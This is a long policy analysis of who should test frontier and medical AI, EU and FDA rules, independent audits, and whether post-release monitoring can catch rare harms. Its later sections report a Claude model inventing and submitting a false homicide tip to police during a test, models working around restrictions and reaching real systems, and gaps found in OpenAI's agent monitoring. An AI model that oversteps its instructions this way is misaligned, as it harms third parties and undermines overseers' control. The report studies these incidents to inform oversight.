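An agency could use a covered frontier model to sort benefit claims. The NSA would have measured how well the model breaks into networks, and the agency would have to test whether it sorts claims properly. Neither rule clearly requires testing whether the model would request access from staff or break in if a missing document were in a locked database.

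## Who should test: model developers, deployers or independent auditors

The NSA can test how well a model hacks without knowing which agencies will use it, and an agency can test how well a product sorts benefit claims without access to the underlying model. Similarly, OpenAI has its models' weights, their training data and versions that don't refuse requests, but it isn't there when a nurse acts on an answer. The hospital can compare answers with what happened to its patients, but it usually can't examine the model. Often another company pays to use the model and builds the product that the hospital buys.

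### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), which draws on safety engineering, calls work on a model's general abilities upstream safety and work on a product in the setting where it is used downstream safety. Dangerous-capability evaluation is mostly upstream, and domain validation is downstream.

Downstream engineers start from a hazard, a situation that could cause harm, such as a pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. They work backwards to the faults that could produce it, such as a sticking valve, and forwards from each part's known failures to the effect on the whole machine. Then they change the design so that no single fault can cause the hazard. Their safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. A humanoid robot would need different safety cases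 for a care home, where it might grip a frail person too hard, and for a factory, where maintenance staff are probably most at risk.

Upstream work has no such chain from fault to harm. Developers measure an ability, add safeguards and try to break them. McDermid and colleagues point out that a safety engineer may aim for one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, whereas attempts to bypass models' safeguards have succeeded tens of per cent of the time. They add that the acceptable rate depends on the setting. A model whose safeguards fail against one attempt in ten might be tolerable in a tool restricted to a hospital's pharmacists, but not in a public chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen.

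Engineers have found it hard to assess even simple parts without knowing how they will be used. One of the three authors advised on an electric motor for cars. A car maker might fit one motor to every wheel, one to each front wheel and one to the rear axle, or motors at the back only. The analysis had to cover every arrangement, which made it more complicated than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

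The AI Now Institute reached a similar conclusion in a memo that preceded its report on the FDA. It thinks FDA-style testing fits finished applications best, because testers can check whether a particular product is safe and effective. It calls the difficulties of testing a base model this way "potentially intractable", since nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. It suggests that financial regulation, which has rules for risks to the whole system, may be a better guide for base models. At a minimum, it wants developers to document their models and training data so that others can test the products.

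### Faults that many products share

If product makers and hospitals do all the testing, they may miss faults that come from the model. Products built on one model can all fail in the same way, which engineers call a common mode failure. Suppose a chatbot misses 5% of emergencies and its maker adds an AI checker that also misses 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one emergency in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). If the checker runs on the same model as the chatbot and has exactly the same blind spots, both miss one in 20. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two different models are likely to have similar limitations if their developers trained them on the same data.

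A shared fault can also be too rare for any one hospital to notice. Suppose 200 hospitals use products built on the same model, each hospital tries 300 cases before using its product, and the model makes a particular dangerous mistake in one case in 10,000. Each hospital has about a 3% chance of seeing the mistake. Together they run 60,000 cases and should see it about six times, probably at six different hospitals. The staff at each might well take it for a fluke, but someone who collected all the results would have a good chance of spotting the pattern.

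The model's developer could collect them, but so could a regulator or an association of hospitals. The argument for testing by the developer is much stronger for dangerous capabilities. A hospital has no reason to check whether its appointment assistant can help design a pathogen, and a company that rents the model usually can't get a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

Recital 114 of the EU's AI Act calls for developers to evaluate the most powerful models before first putting them on the market, whether they sell the models alone or as part of a product. This duty applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines partly as risk that can spread "at scale across the value chain".

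A developer can test a model for a few severe dangers, such as hacking and help with weapons, without a complete list of harms, so the AI Now Institute's objection doesn't rule out these tests. But the developer can't certify that the model is safe for every use, which is also what Narayanan and Kapoor meant when they denied that safety is a property of the model.

### Three sets of duties in the EU

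The AI Act divides the work of testing among the developer of a general-purpose model, the provider of a high-risk product (roughly, the company that puts it on the market under its own name) and the deployer.

| Party | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model for companies that build on it. If it has systemic risk, evaluate it, including by adversarial testing | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
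| Provider of a high-risk product | Run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment before sale | December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk product | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and report serious incidents | Same dates as for the provider |

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk products because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one, on quality management. Lawmakers also considered largely exempting medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements but, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, kept AI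 devices under both the Act and device law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can remove duplicate requirements where device law gives equal protection.

The EU therefore already enforces its rules on dangerous models, while the Act's rules for a hospital's AI won't apply for another 20 months. Until then, medical device law gives patients some protection, but Onitiu and colleagues found that it fits products built on language models badly.

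Even after the deployer's duties begin, Article 26 won't require a hospital to measure how accurate a product is on its own patients. The hospital will have to make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative, and keep the product's logs for at least six months. It will also have to suspend use if it has reason to think the product presents a serious enough risk, though it may not notice such a risk without some kind of measurement.

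A hospital can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, an organization takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk product, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then has to hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service might be enough, so a cautious company has good reason to include one.

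The hospital might still get some information from the model's developer. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists a separate duty to supply documentation to companies that build on a model, with an exemption for free open-source models.

### Confidential model files at the FDA

The FDA's discussion paper deals with the same lack of information differently. A device maker would remain responsible for proving that its product is safe and effective. A model's developer could volunteer confidential information in a file, which device makers could cite in their applications with the developer's permission.

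The FDA already accepts files like this from companies that supply a device's materials or packaging, or that sterilize it. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compares the idea to an arrangement for drugs. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to tell its customers what the capsule is made of, but the FDA needs to know to assess a drug that comes in one.

According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a file might describe the model's architecture, where its training data came from, its known failure modes, and its results on health benchmarks and for different patient groups. Many device makers could cite the file instead of resubmitting the same facts. The file would not clear the model for any medical use.

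The scheme's main weakness is that the device maker might never read the file. Suppose a developer knows that its model often confuses two drugs with similar names. Under the EU's Article 25, a company that becomes the provider should hear about this and can test for it, unless the exception applies. Under the FDA's scheme, the reviewer would know, but the company designing the tests might not. The reviewer could ask for a test of drug names, though probably only after the company had finished its main study. Hall Render advises companies to seek audit rights and notice of updates in their contracts. A large device maker may be able to get such terms from a frontier developer, but a start-up probably can't.

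Developers could also decline to take part, but they would have some reason to join if device makers preferred models that came with a file.

### Testing a product on a hospital's own patients

In local validation, a hospital tests a bought product on its own patients before relying on it. The University of Michigan's study of Epic's sepsis model shows how useful this can be. The researchers found the problem using the model's scores and the patients' records, without having to know how Epic had built the model. The result depended partly on which patients the hospital treats and how its doctors already work, so no test by Epic could have fully replaced the researchers' test.

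Local validation is good at finding large failures but not small ones. Suppose a hospital tries a chatbot on 1,000 patient questions, ten of which come from people who need urgent care. If the chatbot catches all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 69% to 100%. That is enough to rule out a product as bad as Epic's, but not to distinguish a chatbot that catches 95% of emergencies from one that catches 80%. If the chatbot caught 95 of 100 urgent cases, the interval would be about 89% to 98%, but the hospital would need about 10,000 questions to find 100 urgent cases.

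A small hospital can't do this testing alone and may have no staff who know how. Several hospitals could use the same test and pool their results, which would also help them find rare faults that their products share. The pooled results could still hide one hospital where the product does badly, for instance because many of its patients speak another language, so each hospital should also look at its own results.

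Hospitals aren't neutral testers either. A manager who has just signed a five-year contract won't want to find out that the product doesn't work, so the hospital should run the test before it signs.

### What an auditor has to see

Developers, product makers and hospitals all have something to lose from a bad result. This is the main argument for an independent audit, an examination by a body that did not build the system and does not gain if it passes. McDermid and colleagues note that in traditional safety engineering, the developers do much of the analysis because they know the design, and outsiders then check it. Systems that could do more harm generally require more independent checkers.

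An auditor of a hospital product mainly needs patient records, the product's logs, and time with the people who use it. An auditor of dangerous capabilities needs the model itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access to it:

- With black-box access, auditors send the model questions and read its answers. They may also get a version without refusals or see the model's written reasoning.
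- With grey-box access, they can also do things such as retraining the model on their own data and seeing how probable it considers each possible next word.
- With white-box access, they can examine and change the model's internal states as it works.

The probabilities are useful because some failures are rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor with black-box access would probably need thousands of attempts to see it. An auditor who can see the probabilities may be able to estimate the risk from far fewer. Retraining shows whether the model has an ability that its safety training hides.

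Auditors also need information about the developer's own tests. Otherwise they can't tell whether the developer already found a danger the auditors missed, or whether it published only results obtained with safeguards switched on. The most limited disclosure is a yes or no answer, as when OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. This is better than nothing but hard to check.

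Outside evaluators lack time more than any other resource. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had about a week. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that evaluators still don't get much more time. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

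Giving auditors more access creates risks for the developer. An auditor could work out secret details of the model's design from its output probabilities, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. A malicious auditor could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving auditors accounts that expire, and recording what the auditors do. They would reserve the deepest access for models with a large jump in abilities or cases where the release depends on the result, and consider black-box access enough for a minor update.

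METR had unusually deep access in 2026, when one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organization, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. They found several gaps. Outsiders with access only to the public version of a model couldn't have done this test.

METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation, but the European Commission can demand access. Its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows it to ask for the weights, the source code and any access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see which tests the evaluators run. This conflicts with Charnock and colleagues' advice to keep audit trails. Logs protect the developer from a dishonest auditor, but a developer that can see the tests might train the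 model to pass them. Perhaps somebody other than the developer should keep the logs.

### Who pays the auditor

A company that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient auditor, and the auditor may hope for more work. Much of the outside testing of frontier models raises a less familiar conflict of interest, because evaluators need the developer's permission to do it. An evaluator who will want early access to the next model has some reason to soften criticism of the current one, even if no money changes hands. Charnock and colleagues' claim that external reviewers have no clear conflict of interest therefore seems too generous.

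Government funding removes evaluators' dependence on the developer's money. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess frontier models alongside the NSA. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from developers. They already have secure buildings and staff who know AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

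This would be clearly better than having the NSA check its own judgments. But the centres work for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA and wants to use the most capable models. They would therefore not be fully independent of the NSA, though they would be independent of OpenAI.

Fees from the whole industry are another possibility. The FDA charges companies for reviewing their products, which lets it hire enough reviewers. The AI Now Institute complains that the FDA also has to submit its budgets regularly to these companies, which gives them leverage over it. A fixed levy that the companies couldn't renegotiate would avoid most of this problem.

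The European Commission chooses the outside experts who evaluate models on its behalf, though a model's developer can object to the choice. The Commission has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had contracts with any AI company in at least the previous 12 months. If it applies these criteria strictly, it may have trouble finding qualified experts, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

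*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, its frontier AI law, illustrates how few people work in this field. Since finishing their work on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, which don't show that anyone's advice was biased. But they suggest that a ban on past or future ties would exclude many competent people. Disclosure and a waiting period are probably more realistic.

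Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies can then verify the claims. The rationale is that the companies have much of the technical expertise. This works only if the verifiers have enough expertise to catch a misleading claim, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so they may compete with California for the same few experts.

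Medical products may be easier to audit independently, because many statisticians and doctors have never worked for an AI company. The FDA is considering whether qualified outsiders could run benchmarks and maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). An outside body could also keep the test questions secret from the companies.

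### Who would test a hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot for patients who have just gone home after surgery. It reads their discharge notes, answers questions about wounds and medicines, and can alert a nurse. A small company made it using a general-purpose model that it rents from a large developer. The tests could be divided like this:

| Question | Who runs the test | Who checks it |
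|---|---|---|
| Can the model help with weapons or hacking when its safeguards are off? | Model developer | Government institute or independent experts |
| Do the model's refusals still work inside the product? | Product maker | Outside red team |
| Do patients with the chatbot get help when they need it, compared with patients who have only a leaflet and a phone number? | Product maker, in a trial at several hospitals | Medical regulator |
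| Does it work with this hospital's patients, notes and languages? | Hospital | Independent auditor |
| Does a nurse answer the alerts, including at night? | Hospital | Independent auditor |
| Can an outsider use the chatbot to reach patient records? | Product maker and hospital | Outside security firm |

The product maker should run the trial because it can spread the cost over all its customers, and because one hospital would see too few serious infections to learn much. If the maker has given the model extra medical training, it also has to retest whether the model refuses dangerous requests, since that training can remove the refusals. Only the hospital can find out whether its staff read the alerts overnight.

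Each party also needs information from the others. The product maker needs the developer's list of known failures to design a good trial. The hospital needs the trial's results, including which kinds of patients the trial left out, so that it can focus its own test on them. If the hospital finds a fault that seems to come from the model, the product maker has to report it to the developer, because other companies' products may have the same fault. The hospital should write these requirements into the purchase contract, because it has the most bargaining power before it buys.

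If the hospital tries to save money by renting the model and building the chatbot itself, in the EU it could become the provider of a high-risk product. It would then have to do the product maker's share of the work as well as its own. If the supplier's terms prohibited high-risk uses, the hospital might also have to do that work without the supplier's list of known failures.

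## Whether monitoring after release can detect rare catastrophic risks

The hospital in that example may not discover a fault until patients have started using the chatbot. Regulators of drugs and medical devices expect this with some products, so they keep collecting evidence after a product goes on sale, a practice called post-market surveillance. The FDA is considering whether such monitoring could make up for some of the pre-sale uncertainty about generative AI devices. Monitoring for a catastrophe is much harder, because surveillance normally relies on evidence from the first people harmed.

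### How surveillance finds a harmful product

RotaShield, a vaccine against a common stomach virus, went on sale in the US in 1998. About 10,000 babies had received it in trials, and five of them had developed a dangerous blockage of the bowel. Some babies get this condition without the vaccine, and five cases were too few to show that the vaccine was the cause. By July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 further cases to a national database. Many of these babies had fallen ill within days of a dose. Health officials suspended the recommendation to vaccinate while investigators compared vaccinated and unvaccinated babies. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated babies.

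Surveillance of drugs and devices usually follows the same course. People report harms, an analyst notices more reports than expected (a signal), investigators look for the cause, and the regulator or maker issues a warning or a recall. To find a signal, analysts often compare reports about one drug with reports about all the others. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug involve liver failure, compared with 200 of the 100,000 reports about other drugs:

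(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (200 ÷ 100,000) = 10

A common rule of thumb is to look further when this ratio is at least two and there are at least three reports. A high ratio doesn't establish the cause, since a newspaper story about liver failure can also lead doctors to report more cases.

Individual reports are good for finding unusual injuries but poor for finding a small rise in common ones. The painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, but doctors had little reason to blame it for any particular one. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after five years on sale, because the increased risk showed up in a randomized trial testing whether it prevented growths in the bowel. A chatbot that slightly delayed cancer diagnoses would be just as hard to catch from individual reports.

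### Which parts exist for AI

The maker of an AI medical device has to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, normally within 30 days of learning of them. It also has to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody but could hurt someone if they happened again. The recalls described earlier suggest that this system finds faults. The system doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that the FDA doesn't treat as a device, even if many people ask the chatbot about chest pain.

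Newer laws cover the most capable models, but mostly for severe events. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Developers have 24 hours to tell an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. But a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can qualify before anyone is hurt. *Trust but Verify* says California still has to decide how to sort these reports, and recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

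In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents without undue delay. Once the postponed parts of the AI Act apply, makers of high-risk products will usually have 15 days to report them, and less after a death.

The middle of the process, analysis and investigation, is the weakest for AI. Analysts need to know how many reports to expect, which depends on how many people use each model and for what, and only the companies know that. No permanent agency investigates AI accidents as transport agencies investigate plane crashes. But recalls can be faster than for any drug. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes. The US government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn in June, and the European Commission can order a withdrawal. These measures don't work on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

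### The rule of three

Even a perfect reporting system can only support limited conclusions from an absence of harm. Suppose each use of a product causes a certain harm with probability *p*, and the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

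Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It turns a clean record into a limit on how common the harm could still be:

| Uses without harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 500 patients | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 40,000 clinic visits | about 1 in 13,000 |
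| 3 billion conversations | 1 in a billion |

The second row is about the size of the first Kenyan study of AI Consult. Only some of those visits used the tool, so the limit for the tool would be weaker. Even a study of 40,000 visits could easily include no case of a harm that affects one patient in 50,000.

The most popular chatbots probably reach the last row's three billion conversations within weeks, but somebody would have to know that none of them led to harm. If monitoring catches only a share *d* of the harms, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*d* × *n*). With 500 patients and monitoring that catches one harm in ten, the harm rate could be as high as 6% even if no harm is reported. If a conversation helped someone to grow a pathogen, *d* could be close to zero until people fell ill.

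### Why a long clean record is not enough

A rate of one disaster per billion conversations can also be far too high, because at a billion conversations a week it would mean an average of one disaster a week. For catastrophes, it makes more sense to count years. By the same rule, after *t* years without a disaster, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ *t* disasters a year, so one year without a disaster leaves open an average of up to three a year. Starr's target for nuclear power was at most one disaster with 34,000 deaths in 10,000 years. Showing from the record alone that AI met that target would take about 30,000 years without such a disaster.

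RotaShield's harm was visible after 15 reports, when the damage was still small. With an engineered pathogen, the first signal could be the disaster itself.

Drug surveillance also gets help from people who want doctors to know what happened, such as the parents of a sick baby. An attacker using an AI model will try to hide what they are doing, perhaps by spreading innocent-looking questions over several accounts. If the attacker runs a downloaded model, the developer has no conversations to search.

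The rule of three also assumes that the harm rate stays the same, but a stronger model, new supporting software or a different group of users can change it suddenly. A year without observed harm is therefore some evidence about that year's models and criminals, but it may not apply to the next year's. Harms may also not be independent, since one criminal who finds a working method can pass it to hundreds of others.

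### Near misses

The best reply is that disasters seldom come without warning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the way to the same airport and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The US government then set up a system through which aviation staff can report near misses confidentially to NASA.

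Events that could have led to a disaster, called precursors, are more common than disasters and therefore easier to count. For AI, they might include a failed attempt to get help with a pathogen, or a model ignoring a restriction but doing little damage. Suppose monitors see ten such events a year, and one in 200 would normally turn into a disaster. The expected rate is then 10 ÷ 200 a year, or one disaster in 20 years. This estimate is far more useful than the upper bound of three disasters a year obtained from a single year without any.

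Nobody knows the real ratio of precursors to disasters when that kind of disaster has never happened. A regulator can often act without knowing it. For example, United's near miss was reason enough to clarify the instruction. Precursors help most with accidents and careless criminals. A competent group that practises with a downloaded model may produce no visible precursors.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

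Shevlane and colleagues wanted frontier models to be released in stages. A staged release keeps the number of people exposed small until evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with a medical product. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes topical treatment for mild to moderate acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

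Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before a pharmacy receives them. In the second stage, the AI prescribes by itself and doctors review its decisions afterwards. This stage covers about 500 more patients according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, but the first 500 prescriptions according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. After that, doctors review only a sample. Nolla sends complicated cases, and any patient who needs a non-topical drug, to a human clinician.

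The early stages are good at finding common faults. If the AI makes a certain serious mistake with one patient in 50, it has an 87% chance of making it at least once in the first 100 patients, when a doctor can still stop the prescription. If the mistake affects one patient in 500, the chance is only 18% in the first 100 and 63% in the first 500. If it affects one in 5,000, the chance is about 10% in the first 500. Even if no serious mistakes have been seen by the end of the second stage, they could still affect about 0.6% of patients, or 0.5% if that stage ends with the 600th patient.

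Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is a much larger number, but those tests can't reveal harms that appear after treatment starts, such as a rash a week later. The pilot is better at detecting these harms, because Nolla asks its patients to check in every week and moves them to a clinician if the treatment isn't working. The check-ins should catch many harms that patients would never report to a government database.

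Slow harms are more of a problem, because the stages depend on the number of patients, not on how long they have been followed. Doctors generally avoid prescribing retinoids, a group of acne creams, during pregnancy. If an app prescribed one to a woman who didn't yet know she was pregnant, any effect on the baby would appear months later, when the pilot could already be in its loosest stage.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to have an effective plan for monitoring and reducing risks, and lets outside auditors the office has vetted see patient data without names. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm, so it has a financial reason to look for problems. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that the monthly reports include things like the number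 of patients and "any outcomes they've observed". Nolla therefore does most of the observing, and without a comparison group it may be hard to tell whether its patients do better or worse than patients who see a dermatologist.

Still, this seems a reasonable way to introduce an AI that treats mild acne. The possible harms are mostly small, most of them appear in the patient who used the product, and the company can stop prescribing at any time.

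Staged release is less informative about catastrophic misuse. The first 100 acne patients probably resemble the next 1,000, but the trusted partners who get early access to a frontier model do not resemble the criminals who may use it later. If no partner uses the model for an attack, the developer learns almost nothing about what criminals would do with it. Restricting access still delays criminals and gives defenders time, as Project Glasswing did.

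### The FDA's proposed trade

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. Lenz lists the methods under consideration: repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for a decline in performance. The FDA's existing quality rules require companies to retest a released device when they change its design, but a generative AI product can get worse without any deliberate change by its maker. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* points out that the FDA may also have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model.

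An older FDA guidance document already allows data collected after a device goes on sale to settle remaining questions about its effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

The rule of three also shows roughly how much monitoring the bargain would need. Clinicians would have to review about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that occurs in one output in 1,000. At 100 outputs a week, that takes 30 weeks, during which a popular product could make the same error thousands of times. Weekly review of a small sample is therefore a decent way to find common errors but is slow to detect rare ones.

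The FDA has also been looking for better methods since at least September 2025, when it asked for practical advice on performance measures, sources of data and the results that should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It should set those triggers before it gives up evidence that it would otherwise collect before sale. Otherwise a company could gather data for years without anyone having decided what would count as a bad result.

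With that condition, the trade makes sense for harms like a poor choice of acne cream. It would not make sense for an autonomous device whose rare errors could kill a patient within minutes, and the FDA's own risk grid would let the agency treat the two differently.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In an automated test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page described no suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything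 destructive, but did not rule out sending forms.

The police didn't learn about the tip until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since the tip injured nobody.

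The signal led Anthropic to disclose this case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had worked around restrictions. The company described the impact as minimal, notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. It also began changing its training and cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

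The case supports the argument from precursors, because a harmless incident led Anthropic to fix a weakness that could later have done real damage. But it was unusually easy to detect, because the model was working inside Anthropic's own test and Anthropic had the full record. Even so, the warning took nearly three months to reach the police. False tips sent with a downloaded model would be harder to detect, because the person responsible would not report them to the police.

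A developer's search of its own records can also miss cases. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR, so involving an outsider helped.

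Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious. This result is much stronger than that of the first search, partly because finding the known cases helped check the method. It would be stronger still if the method were also tested on cases the searchers did not already know about, and if the reviewer were not Claude, which may share some blind spots with the models it was checking.

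### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

The second case involves real criminals. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Affected organizations in several sectors had reported incidents, and the agency combined their evidence, much as a drug regulator does.

On 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that software makers were repairing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts still had not seen one. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September. The public warning therefore came up to about twelve weeks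 after the rise began, although the agency had been predicting one in the meantime.

The attackers were also fairly easy to spot. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that they used software originally written for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and their activity on the networks they attacked was conspicuous. The NCSC warned that future tools may be stealthier. If some attackers already use such tools, the agency's evidence will understate the problem.

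The NCSC responded with advice, and it believes good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. But it had no product to recall, and the attackers could switch between tools or open models. The organizations that most needed the advice had presumably ignored it before.

A week later, on 1 December, NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). This call was based on AISI's Zero Energy test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The agency now wanted organizations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. Incident reports had shown what criminals were doing with cheap models. The test also gave defenders some warning of what stronger models could do once criminals obtained them.

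### Which harms monitoring can cover

Monitoring works best when the harm is small at first, somebody notices it and the maker can correct it. These conditions vary a good deal between kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | What monitoring can do |
|---|---|
| Frequent mistakes with visible results, such as an unsuitable acne cream | Find them quickly, through follow-up of patients and review of samples |
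| Rare and unusual injuries | Find them once many users' reports are in one place, after some people have been hurt |
| A small rise in a common harm, such as late cancer diagnoses | Find it only with a comparison group |
| Repeated crimes, such as ordinary hacking | Reveal a trend after weeks or months, mostly among careless attackers |
| Models that ignore restrictions | Catch it in the developer's own records, if the developer searches them well |
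| A single catastrophic attack, such as the release of an engineered pathogen | Pick up some precursors, but not show that the risk is acceptably low |

In the third row, reports from users can't replace a trial, which matters to people who want proof that medical AI works. In the last row, a government that waits for reports of harm has in effect decided to act after the first disaster. It needs pre-release evidence, even if it is as imperfect as the capability tests described earlier.

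## What frequent model updates do to trials and pre-release tests

Evidence collected before release describes the version tested, and AI companies change their models often. A drug has a fixed composition, so a trial of this year's tablets also applies to next year's. Developers may retrain or update an AI system at any time, which is why Rokach says trials of medical AI often evaluate "moving targets".

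A model's name doesn't always identify a version. Developers commonly offer dated snapshots, which stay the same, and general names that point to the current snapshot. OpenAI tells programmers it will regularly update the snapshot behind one of its names. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a study of chatbots in dementia care, lists the model names in its published code, and one ends in "latest". It warns that these names may not match the exact versions used when the study ran in April 2026. If someone repeated the study and got a different result, it would be hard to tell whether the models had changed.

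### One trial and 18 months of releases

The UK trial of medical chatbots shows how far a result can fall behind. This timeline combines the dates that Bean and colleagues give for the trial with OpenAI's releases, as listed by AI News Today and in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 August 2024 | The trial begins collecting data on GPT-4o and two other models |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model |
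| 14 October 2024 | Data collection ends |
| January to May 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, and adds GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 22 January 2026 | OpenAI changes the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant |
| 9 February 2026 | A journal publishes the trial |
| 10 February 2026 | OpenAI changes the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

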